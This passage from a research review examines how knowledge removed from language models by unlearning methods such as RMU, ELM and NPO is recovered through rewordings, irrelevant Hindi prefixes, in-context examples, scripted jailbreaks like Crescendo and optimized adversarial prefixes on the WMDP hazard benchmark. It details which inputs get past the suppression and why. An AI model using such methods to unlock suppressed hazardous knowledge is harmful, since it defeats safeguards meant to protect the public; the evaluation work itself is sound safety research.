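Jang and colleagues tried most of these rewordings on a wider range of unlearning methods, testing eight on models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3). They also scored the probabilities of the answer letters, which removes the problem of non-answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the reworded questions.

One prompt stood out. When they put a few paragraphs of irrelevant Hindi text before the English question, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B gave the right answer 57.3% of the time. The original Zephyr scored 66.5% on the ordinary questions. Measured by letter probabilities, the ELM model went from 30.2% to 57.1%, which is 74% of the gap. Willingness to answer can't explain this, since the model gave a valid letter 94% of the time without the Hindi text and 99% with it. (The ordinary written-answer score of 18.3% in their results looks like a misprint,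 because the other figures in the same row imply 28.6%.)

This is perhaps the easiest rewording result to interpret, because the question itself is unchanged and the Hindi text contains no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. The effect also appears in every ELM model tested. The Mistral version's score rose from 28.9% to 47.2%, and the scores of three Llama-3 versions rose by between 21 and 25 points.

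It is less clear why adding irrelevant Hindi text works. Irrelevant English or Latin text added about 10 points on Zephyr in one scoring run and between 5 and 8 in another, but hardly anything on Mistral, so putting just any text before the question isn't enough. Translating the question into Hindi left the ELM model at 29.3%, so a Hindi prompt isn't enough either. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi is split into tokens might disrupt the learned suppression. Mistral and Llama-3 use different token vocabularies, so a quirk of one vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

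The other methods barely moved. Besides RMU, ELM and gradient difference, they tested:

- RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which also trains the model against disturbances to its activations;
- representation rerouting (RR) and representation noising (RepNoise), which, like RMU, alter activations on hazardous text;
- tamper attack resistance (TAR), which aims to survive later fine-tuning;
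- PullBack & proJect (PB&J).

The table gives letter-probability scores on WMDP biology, in per cent, for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under ten rewordings each.

| Method | Ordinary question | Hindi text in front | Best rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 (Hindi text) |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 (Latin text) |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 (poem) |
| RMU with LAT | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 (terms replaced with letters) |
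| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 (terms replaced with letters) |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 (plain words) |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 (Hindi text) |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 (Latin text) |

Picking the best of ten prompts can add about two points by luck, so apart from ELM, only TAR shows a gain that might be worth following up. On the RMU version of Zephyr, the best of 19 rewordings was irrelevant Latin text, which raised the letter score from 30.2% to 33.4%. This prompt also ranked first in a second scoring run, so the gain may be real, but it closes only 9% of the gap and did not appear clearly in the two RMU versions of Llama-3.

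### What the valid answers and the probes add

The RMU version of Zephyr gave a valid letter on 37% of the ordinary questions, and about 39% of those answers were right. Jang and colleagues take this as some support for the view that the model still has the knowledge and mainly fails to write it down. Their letter scores count against this. If the model knew the answers to the other 63% but produced gibberish, the right letter should still have been the most probable one more often than chance, but it was the most probable 25.2% of the time, about what chance would give.

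All of this model's above-chance performance therefore comes from the questions it gives a proper answer to. Plausibly, these questions resemble the forget set less, so RMU disrupts the activations less and the model works more or less normally. It would help to know how the original Zephyr does on the same questions, but they don't report this.

They also trained linear probes to read the right answer from the residual stream at each layer. On the RMU model the probes recovered nothing useful, as Li and colleagues had reported. On the ELM model, probe accuracy was high when the Hindi text came first, but without that text the knowledge was much harder to read from the activations.

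The ELM result suggests where the suppression happens. If ELM only stopped the model from stating an answer it had already worked out, probes on the middle layers should have found that answer on the ordinary question too. They found it clearly only when the Hindi text preceded the question, so on an ordinary question the suppression seems to act earlier, before the model has retrieved the fact. This fits poorly with the same paper's description of ELM as suppressing knowledge "at the output level", and better with its later remark that suppression mostly happens in the model's internal representations.

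The RMU result is much weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as successfully removing the targeted knowledge because neither rewording nor probing recovered it. But RMU swamps the activations that the probes read. Łucki and colleagues recovered the knowledge from the same model by removing directions from its activations, so RMU had not removed it. Rewording probably fails on RMU because the new question is still about the same subject, which an early layer detects regardless of wording.

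### Forgetting across languages

Translating the WMDP questions recovered little knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and ELM, but several 2026 papers find that unlearning in one language often fails to carry over to others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that unlearning in English typically transfers only partly to other languages. The paper attributes this to a model's representations of the same fact in two languages, which only partly overlap, so removing the fact in one language can leave traces in the other.

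The largest of these studies, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. It applies unlearning in one of them, then measures how much access remains through each of the others. Unlearning blocked access through fewer than 20% of the others as completely as through the language it was applied in. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tested Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, found that forgetting often spreads between closely related languages but weakens across more distant ones and across scripts. Unlearning in language A may also affect language B more than unlearning in B affects A.

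The result also depends on how the tester scores the answers. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), many facts seemed almost entirely lost when the model had to produce the exact answer, but a measure of similarity in meaning still detected clear signs of them. None of the six methods the paper compared could reliably control how far forgetting spread across languages, whether the aim was to forget in every language or only in one.

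These results may not conflict with the WMDP results. The multilingual studies test individual facts, while the WMDP forget sets cover a whole field, and RMU disrupts the model's representations of anything related to that field. If a model represents a Bengali question about viruses much as it represents the English one, RMU would disrupt both. Alternatively, Zephyr-7B may be so weak in Bengali that it would fail the translated questions even without unlearning. The published WMDP results can't distinguish between these explanations.

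### Indirect questions

A tester can also leave the unlearned fact out of the question and ask about something that follows from it. Suppose a model has unlearned that a person was a citizen of France. The tester asks which continent the person's country of citizenship is on, without mentioning France. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the model has to recall one fact and combine it with another.

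*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* builds such questions from two collections of facts, one about the real world and one from the Harry Potter books. It uses six patterns of reasoning. The citizenship question is a chain. Other patterns apply a general rule to a case, reason backwards from a false consequence, carry a property over to another name for the same thing, find what two things share, or rule out all the alternatives but one. The benchmark applies six unlearning methods to three models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and measures forget quality:

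forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

A value of 100% means the model no longer gets any question right, and 0% means unlearning changed nothing. Each kind of question has its own "before" score because the original models got 83% to 85% of direct questions right, but only 61% to 66% of multi-hop ones.

For some methods, direct questions greatly overstate the forgetting. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality was 71.9% on direct questions, 31.4% on elimination and 26.8% on backward reasoning. RMU on the same model showed the opposite pattern for elimination, with 22.0% on direct questions and 81.3% on elimination. Across all models and methods, unlearning affected the multi-hop form less than the direct form in 62 of 108 comparisons, so indirect questions are only slightly better overall at recovering knowledge, and the type of indirect question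 matters more than indirectness itself.

The advantage of multi-hop questions is clearer when the benchmark adds a recovery method. Two of its three methods, sampling several answers and repeating the question's key words, leave the weights unchanged. With these two, recovery was higher for multi-hop questions in 26 of 36 comparisons. Those comparisons exclude the third method, which changes the weights by rounding them to a lower precision.

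Multi-hop questions have their own weaknesses as evidence about the weights, because a model can sometimes answer them without knowing the fact being tested. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a guess at the continent is more likely to be right, and the sampling method adds to the chance of a lucky guess by counting a question as recovered if any of five attempts succeeds. A person's name may also suggest Europe to a model that no longer knows the country. A question that works by elimination has to name the alternatives to rule out, which may give away part of the answer. If both the original and the unlearned model can work out the answer from the prompt, forget quality will be low even if the fact is no longer in the weights.

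Retained knowledge alone can't explain some of the figures. One method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, had a forget quality of −54.8% on questions that apply a rule to a case, meaning the model got over 50% more of them right after unlearning than before. Unlearning can't have taught the model those facts, so it must have changed how the model handles such questions.

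None of these results are about WMDP. The knowledge it covers is probably well suited to this kind of test, since technical facts depend on each other more than facts about celebrities do. But a multi-hop version would need careful checks that no question reveals the knowledge the model was supposed to have lost.

### Asking the original model the same questions

Rewording can change a score for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Translation makes questions harder for a small model that has seen little text in the target language, and replacing jargon can make questions easier. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may drop a detail or add a hint.

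To control for this, the tester gives the original model the same reworded questions. For any version v of the test, let O(v) be the original model's score and U(v) the unlearned model's. The tester compares the remaining loss, O(v) − U(v), with the loss on the ordinary questions. A smaller loss indicates recovered knowledge only if U has risen, because a fall in O just means the questions have become harder.

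Suppose the original model scores 66% in English and 36% in Bengali, and the unlearned model scores 30% in both. Unlearning has lowered the score by 36 points in English and 6 in Bengali. Translating the questions into Bengali has recovered nothing, but even a model with its knowledge fully intact would have scored only 6 points higher, so the failure is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

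Lynch and colleagues ran this control in 2024, and its result kept them from drawing a firm conclusion from their Spanish and Russian prompts. Neither Doshi and Cooper Stickland nor Jang and colleagues report it for WMDP, which makes their translated scores hard to interpret. For example, the Llama-3 model unlearned with LLMU had an adjusted score of 43.2% in Hindi, and the original model scored 71.0% in English. If the original would score about the same in Hindi, unlearning lowered the Hindi score by about 28 points. If it would score only 48%, LLMU barely reduced the model's performance in Hindi.

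A model may also score low on translated questions because it has trouble writing in that language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that models did much better when they could answer in a different language from the question, which suggests that they had found the fact but couldn't express it in the question's language. Unlearning also tended to spread more between the language pairs that gained more from this, with a correlation of 0.50. Writing should be less of an obstacle on WMDP, where the model only needs to give a single letter. For questions with free-text answers, a tester could translate the question but ask for the reply in English.

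The lack of this control mainly weakens negative results and claims about what share of the gap a translation recovered. It matters less when the score rises a lot. The ELM model gained 27 points from Hindi text unrelated to biology, and that gain would not be evidence that the knowledge was gone, whatever the original Zephyr scored.

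## Adding examples or passages to the prompt

Testers also put text in front of the question, such as worked examples, a passage on the subject or an earlier conversation. The Hindi text that raised the ELM models' scores was unusual because it had nothing to do with biology. Most added text is about the subject, so it can raise the score even of a model that never had the knowledge.

### Format, reminders and teaching

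Added context can raise a score in three ways. It can show the answer format, so that the model writes a letter instead of gibberish. It can supply the answer, either by stating it or by giving facts from which the model can work it out. Or it can cue the model with the subject and so bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Only a gain of this third kind is evidence that the weights kept the knowledge.

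Scoring answers by letter probabilities or giving credit for non-answers removes most of the format effect. Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied neither correction to the gains they reported from worked examples.

Teaching is harder to rule out, partly because examples can teach a model shortcuts as well as facts. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. A model with no knowledge of biology could learn to do this from a few worked examples and score about 20 points above chance. *Deep Ignorance* therefore scores its models on 868 of the questions, excluding those that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone.

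The risk of teaching grows as the context gets closer to the forgotten material, and is greatest when a passage states the answer outright.

### Harmless conversation before the request

In *ST²U*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an innocent conversation makes a later hazardous request more likely to succeed. They measured how often replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disclosed the target knowledge. The original model disclosed it in 91.1% of replies to WMDP requests. Of the methods tested, only RMU changes the weights. In-context unlearning (ICUL) works through the prompt, and SEGUE adjusts next-token probabilities. SCANS and the paper's own method, also called ST²U, adjust activations as the model runs.

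| Method | Ordinary WMDP request (%) | After harmless conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.8 | 32.4 |
| ICUL | 82.8 | 89.1 |
| SCANS | 53.1 | 66.5 |
| SEGUE | 32.3 | 45.7 |
| ST²U | 13.8 | 17.6 |

The two columns come from separate experiments, which apparently used the same kind of request. If they are comparable, the conversation recovered about 18% of the RMU model's gap. RMU's rise of 12.6 points is close to the 13.4 points for SCANS and SEGUE, where the knowledge is certainly still in the weights. This is weak evidence that RMU also suppresses knowledge. For SCANS, SEGUE and ST²U, the measure counts only knowledge that was first suppressed and then reappeared, whereas for RMU it counts any disclosure. Rewording the request also took the RMU model to 27.6%, so part of the rise may come from any change to the prompt.

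Surrounding a request with unrelated questions seems to have less effect than a conversation that steers step by step towards the hazardous subject, at least against ELM. Chen and colleagues ran sessions in which five MMLU questions surrounded a single WMDP request. Their own method leaked target knowledge in 15.7% of these sessions, not much more than the 13.8% for single requests. Crescendo, a jailbreak that scripts a gradual conversation, raised the WMDP biology accuracy of an ELM version of Zephyr-7B from 26.6% to 54.1% but left the RMU version near chance.

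### Biology examples at three distances

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) more systematically varies how close the added examples are to the hazardous topics. Its benchmark, WMDP++, puts questions with correct answers before each WMDP question. These examples come from high-school and college biology, from safe questions on neighboring topics, or from WMDP itself. A prompt with WMDP examples resembles one from a user who already knows something about the hazardous field and wants to learn more.

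They tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. SimNPO is NPO without the comparison with the original model. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning update that would interfere with retain-set text. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology, taking the most probable letter as the model's answer.

| Model and method | No examples | School and college biology | Safe neighbouring questions | WMDP questions |
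|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 39.1 | 34.3 | 29.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 39.7 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
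| SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

On Zephyr, examples from school and college biology recovered 74% of the ELM model's gap, the safe neighbouring questions 52% and the WMDP questions 33%. If the examples had taught the model hazardous biology, the WMDP questions should have helped most, but they helped least. The original Zephyr's score also dipped slightly with every set of examples, so they can't have given away many answers. The idea that the examples helped by showing the answer format doesn't fit well either, because the scoring ignores non-answers, and the sample prompt in the paper shows example answers in words, while the model's score depends on letters.

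The ELM model therefore still held much of the knowledge, and the examples made it accessible again. "Reminder" may be too specific a term, since Hindi text unrelated to biology had raised an ELM version of Zephyr to about the same score. Perhaps many kinds of preceding text weaken ELM's suppression, and hazardous examples work less well because they also trigger it. The effect depends on the model, since the same school questions recovered only 16% of the gap on Llama-3.

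Adding examples lowered every other method's score. Diamant and colleagues correctly conclude that examples generally fail to bring the knowledge back, but these failures are probably weak evidence about what the models retain. Five of the scores in the table are 24.67%, as one would expect if the models were choosing the same letter every time. The pattern is clearer on the 100 safe neighbouring questions, where the four methods other than ELM scored exactly 25% in 14 of 16 cases with examples in the prompt. Without examples, the SimNPO version of Zephyr had scored 67% on these questions.

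The examples evidently disabled these models instead of recovering any knowledge. This is probably because the unlearning disrupts how the models process text about biology, and the examples added more of that text to the prompt. The knowledge may well have survived, since the SimNPO version of Llama-3 scored 60.1% with an optimized prefix.

### Summaries and opening lines

The prompt can also include a passage about the forgotten material. Lynch and colleagues tested this, under the name in-context relearning, on the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Before each prompt they put either the first few lines of the first book or a one- or three-paragraph summary of the series written by GPT-4. They meant the summaries to leave out anything that would complete the test prompts. The model's Familiarity score rose above its baseline of 0.09, and its deficit against the original model fell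 below 77%.

The added context was meant to bring back suppressed knowledge that it did not itself supply, but the Familiarity score makes it hard to tell whether it did. A continuation earns full marks if it contains a name unique to the series that was not in the prompt. Even the short summary mentions Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Hogwarts and Voldemort. If the grader saw only the sentence to be continued, the unlearned model could have earned full marks by copying a name from the summary. Copying would have raised the original model's score less, because that model could already produce the names without the summary, so the gap between the two models' scores would also have narrowed.

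This problem can occur even when a tester tries to avoid it. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated jailbreak from their benchmark because the language model that wrote its prompts repeatedly included clues to the answers.

### Giving the knowledge back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that context can undo even perfect unlearning. In their example, a model understands animals through simpler concepts. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger. The model keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them to reason about zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and have the model reason about tigers as before.

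They call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed knowledge, their claim is that some added context gives

M̂(context + x) ≈ M(x).

The argument is that no unlearning method can remove knowledge more completely than never training on it, and even a model that never trained on the knowledge can learn it from the prompt if it is good enough at using new information there. Unlearning therefore can't control what a capable model produces, so the developer also needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Removing the basic concepts as well would prevent this learning but would also damage permitted uses. For chemical weapons, it might mean removing the chemistry that students need.

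Shumailov and colleagues assume that removal is complete and ask what the model can do once somebody supplies the knowledge again. Saying that unlearning is incomplete is a different claim, about what remains in the weights, and a tester can demonstrate it only with a prompt that doesn't supply the missing knowledge. If a passage contains the answer and the unlearned model then gets the question right, the result supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument but isn't evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argues that unlearning often falls short of both aims.

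Their paper reports no experiments. The practical danger depends on how much the user must supply. Someone who can paste in a complete hazardous procedure already has it, and as *Deep Ignorance* points out, a person can also use a search tool without the model's help. The argument is more worrying when a user can supply a few harmless-looking definitions and the model can derive the rest from permitted knowledge.

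### How much information the context can carry

Feng and colleagues criticize many evaluations of unlearning for putting substantial new information into the model. They estimated how much an optimized prefix could carry, using the one from Łucki and colleagues as their example. Picking out one of four options takes 2 bits, so supplying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

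A prefix of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix therefore has room for the answers. It would need much less room to reach 55% accuracy, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. The minimum is about 380 bits, according to the rate-distortion formula, which gives the fewest bits needed for a chosen accuracy.

The prefix has room for the answers but may not contain them, since the search used only six questions. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried to inject knowledge through a prefix. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix on that copy with seven of the questions. The prefix raised the score of the original model, without this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge, but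 the original model may instead have picked up a shortcut or used knowledge that it had failed to show before. In any case, this model had undergone no unlearning, so a 14-point rise does not necessarily mean that a prompt has lifted suppression.

They did not test ordinary passages or worked examples, but the same criticism applies to both. The most important factor is whether the tester uses one context for the whole benchmark or picks a new one for each question. A single set of school biology questions can't contain much information about 1,273 separate WMDP answers, but a passage chosen for one question needs to supply only 2 bits, which can fit in a single sentence.

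In another experiment, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, so the benchmark must contain regularities that help a model answer without knowing the facts. Worked examples in the prompt, especially ones from the benchmark itself, could reveal similar regularities without any training.

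Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may supply. When a test adds text to the prompt, the tester could report the text's length, its source and whether it changed from question to question.

### The same context for a model that never saw the data

The best control is to give the same context to a model that never trained on the forgotten material. Any rise in that model's score must come from the context showing the answer format, allowing shortcuts or teaching the material. Suppose the context raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 50% and the control's from 30% to 42%. Then only 8 points of the unlearned model's 20-point gain might reflect retained knowledge.

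Such controls are rare because they require training a model from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One, trained on unfiltered data, scored about 50% on WMDP biology. For others, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They also applied circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting, to the unfiltered model, which produced a model that had learned the material before it was suppressed.

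They gave these models the same 16 worked examples. The filtered models then scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones. Only the circuit-broken models had learned the material and then had it suppressed, so their lower scores provide no sign that the examples recovered it. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models soon regained their WMDP performance, while the filtered models did not improve. The circuit-broken models therefore still had knowledge that the worked examples had not recovered.

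A second experiment used passages that contain the answer. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered them "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with it. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version. This result gives Shumailov and colleagues' argument the experimental support it had lacked. It also means that an unlearned model's success on an open-book test is no evidence that it retained the knowledge, because models trained without the knowledge succeed too.

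Filtered models with circuit breaking added tended to fail even with the abstract in the prompt. The open-book test is therefore a useful check on negative results. If a model can't use an answer given in the prompt, it would probably also fail to use one stored in its weights, so its low closed-book score is weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge. This check would be worth running on the RMU and NPO models whose scores fell to chance when Diamant and colleagues added examples to their prompts.

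Filtered models aren't perfect controls, because a filter can miss documents and a model trained on less biology may also be worse at using a biology passage. But the *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so a tester could apply unlearning to the unfiltered one and use a filtered one as the control. Neither Diamant and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a comparison.

### Rises from unrelated and related context

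If unrelated examples raise the score by more than format and shortcuts can explain, the weights still hold knowledge of the subject, because the examples contained none. The Hindi text is the clearest case, followed by school biology, which shares a subject with WMDP but is unlikely to contain its specialist answers.

If a model scores higher when the prompt includes related passages, it may have remembered the answers or read them in the passages. A tester without a filtered model for comparison could adapt the design that Deeb and Roger used for fine-tuning, by putting some of the forgotten facts in the prompt and asking about others that nobody could infer from them. A higher score on those other facts would then point to retained knowledge, provided the tester had ruled out format and shortcuts as explanations.

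## Jailbreak prompts and optimized prefixes

A jailbreak against an ordinary chat model has to get past a refusal. Most unlearned models don't refuse, so a jailbreak that recovers knowledge from them must work differently, most likely by keeping the model from detecting a hazardous subject. If the model suppresses knowledge only after detecting the subject, the right input could make it answer as it did before unlearning.

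Some testers use ready-made jailbreaks, which people wrote for other models. Others use an optimized prefix, a string of tokens that an automated search finds for a particular model. The tester puts this prefix before every question.

### What sets off the suppression

Łucki and colleagues started by chatting with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It responded normally on harmless subjects, but when they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the first pieces of advice made sense, then spelling mistakes appeared, and the rest was nonsense. Asking about viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The model was evidently reacting to particular words, regardless of the question's purpose.

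The activations also show that once a single word has triggered RMU, the disturbance carries over to the rest of the prompt. In one hazardous prompt, all the tokens from the first fragment of the word "virulence" onwards had very similar activations at the last layer that RMU had trained, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The tokens before that word did not, and the original model showed no such jump in similarity.

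They then tried small changes to the text of the WMDP questions. Changes at regular intervals hardly affected the score. When they chose the changes using knowledge of what triggers RMU, the score rose sharply, to within 2.2 points of the original model's score on the same altered questions. These questions also recovered more knowledge from the NPO and DPO models, although the changes were not designed for them. Because the changes differed from question to question, they could have contained hints, but the researchers did not use the correct answers to choose them. For RMU, this is good evidence that suppression depends on the model recognizing a trigger, and that changing the input can prevent that recognition.

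### Why the standard attack failed

GCG, the standard automated attack, failed when Li and colleagues tried it on their own unlearned model. They removed the answer options and judged the model's free-text answers, so the test produced no WMDP score. In their appendix, they call the attacked model CUT, the name of RMU's predecessor. This may just be a leftover label, but it leaves some doubt about which method they attacked.

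Two explanations of the failure have little to do with whether the model kept the knowledge. The first is that GCG looks for a string that makes the model start a compliant reply, and a good start doesn't help with an RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a correct answer, it still lapsed into gibberish. An attack with that aim will therefore fail even if the knowledge is intact. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes the failure instead to the gradients that GCG uses to choose changes to the string. These are unreliable in an RMU model, so GCG chooses the wrong changes. The paper describes this as a defence, but misleading the search doesn't show whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

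### What an adaptive prefix recovered

Łucki and colleagues fitted their adaptive prefix on six WMDP questions, apparently separately for each unlearned model, and then used it on the whole benchmark. The table gives biology scores only without the chat template, but it gives the gap recovered both with and without it.

| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | With prefix (%) | Gap recovered, no template | Gap recovered, with template |
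|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47% | 55% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 58% | 53% |

The prefix recovered more from the RMU model than from the model trained only to refuse. On cybersecurity, it raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 35.3%, which closed about half of a much narrower gap.

NPO was the most resistant method without the template, and Łucki and colleagues see its resistance across their tests as a sign of deeper unlearning. The prefix results support this only weakly, because NPO and DPO are about equally resistant with the template. It is also less clear that the prefix works on these two models by preventing recognition, since it might instead counteract the suppression at a later stage.

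Luck in choosing a prefix can't explain the RMU result. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 prefixes of varying strength for the RMU model, and picking the best of 24 equally good ones would add less than three points. The main thing missing is the original model's score with the same prefix. (Many answers that the RMU model writes out under a prefix are confident and wrong, a separate problem from the score.)

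### The case for adaptive tests

A prefix designed to attack RMU recovered most of the model's lost score, even though paraphrases, translations into less common languages, harmful examples and changes to the chat markup had not made the model noticeably more responsive. The earlier failures therefore showed the limits of those tests. Łucki and colleagues compare this with computer security, where new defences often withstand existing attacks but fail against the first attack designed for them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs.

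Papers that propose new unlearning methods still rely on ready-made jailbreaks. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) rewrites the WMDP cybersecurity questions in four fixed styles. It claims that its own method resists them best, with a score that never exceeds 25%. But the unlearned model already scored 23.9% on the ordinary questions, and the four styles were not designed around the way it suppresses knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses two stock jailbreak prompts on the TOFU benchmark. The failure of such prompts is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

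Prompt format can also hide a successful attack. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial strings that worked only with the chat template or only without it. In the most extreme case, the score was 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without. Someone who tested that string only without the template would have reported that the model resisted the attack.

### WMDP++ and its safe neighbouring questions

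WMDP++, the benchmark by Diamant and colleagues whose worked examples mostly failed to recover anything, also reports a worst-case accuracy. This is the highest score under any of three attacks: the prefix search from Łucki and colleagues, Crescendo, and a second scripted conversation called a dialogue injection attack.

The benchmark also measures damage to knowledge close to the forgotten subject. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions in each subject into 25 categories and wrote four safe questions per category, for 100 questions each on biology and cybersecurity. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly, compared with 69.1% on WMDP, so the safe questions are much easier than the hazardous ones they are meant to resemble. They are still useful for detecting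 damage because the original model's high score leaves room for a large drop.

The table gives percentage accuracy for biology.

| Model and method | Ordinary WMDP questions | Worst case under attack | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | not reported | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
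| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | not reported | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

On Llama-3, RMU and SimNPO perform almost identically on ordinary questions, but the attacks recovered 7% of the gap from RMU and 79% from SimNPO. The choice of attack mattered just as much. Both scripted conversations left the OrthoGrad model at 24.7%, while the prefix raised it to 62.5%. A tester who used only the conversations would have concluded that OrthoGrad was as robust as RMU.

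The worst-case score covers only the three attacks, not the ordinary question, which is why the SimNPO version of Zephyr appears to do worse under attack than without one. When this happens, the ordinary score is the better lower limit on what the model knows.

### Resistance or damage

Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is by far the most robust of the five methods. On Llama-3, however, their RMU model lost 20 points on MMLU and fell to chance on harmless questions about neighbouring topics. A model that can't answer easy questions about ordinary biology may resist a prefix because it no longer works properly on biology. The problem is even clearer in their cybersecurity model, which scored 26.6% both before and under attack but only 23.0% on MMLU. It was failing on every subject, so its resistance isn't evidence of anything specific to cybersecurity.

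SimNPO complicates this explanation. The SimNPO version of Llama-3 looks about as damaged as the RMU version, with 37.1% on MMLU and 29% on the neighbouring questions, yet the prefix brought back most of its hazardous knowledge. A model that scores low on safe questions can therefore still be vulnerable to the attack. Perhaps SimNPO suppressed the safe knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge and the prefix released both, while RMU did lasting damage. Putting the same prefix before the MMLU and neighbouring questions would test this, but Diamant and colleagues don't report those scores.

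RMU doesn't have to damage Llama-3 this much. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a study of jailbreaks by human testers, searched for training settings and produced an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that kept its MMLU score while its WMDP score fell. RMU's apparent robustness on Llama-3 in WMDP++ may therefore be due more to one training run than to the method.

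### Two scores for the same Zephyr model

Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues attacked the same public RMU version of Zephyr, which had lost only about one point on MMLU, so damage to the model can't explain their results. Łucki and colleagues' prefix reached 53.9%, closing 70% of the gap, and Diamant and colleagues' prefix reached 36.4%, closing 14%.

Since the weights were identical, the difference must come from the tests, and there are several likely causes. Łucki and colleagues made adjustments specifically for RMU, while Diamant and colleagues describe a single configuration for all five unlearning methods. The search is also erratic, and Łucki and colleagues had at least 24 prefixes to compare, whereas Diamant and colleagues appear to have used one per model. The prompt format may have differed too, which alone can change the score by 20 points. Nobody has published a run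 that changes one of these factors at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

A third result makes the prefix search look even more erratic. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) used the same kind of search on an RMU model, which scored 27.4% on biology, compared with 28.0% without an attack. Directional ablation raised the same model's score to 61.2%, so the knowledge was still there, and the search missed it even though its designers had adapted it to RMU. Even an adaptive test can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what the weights contain.

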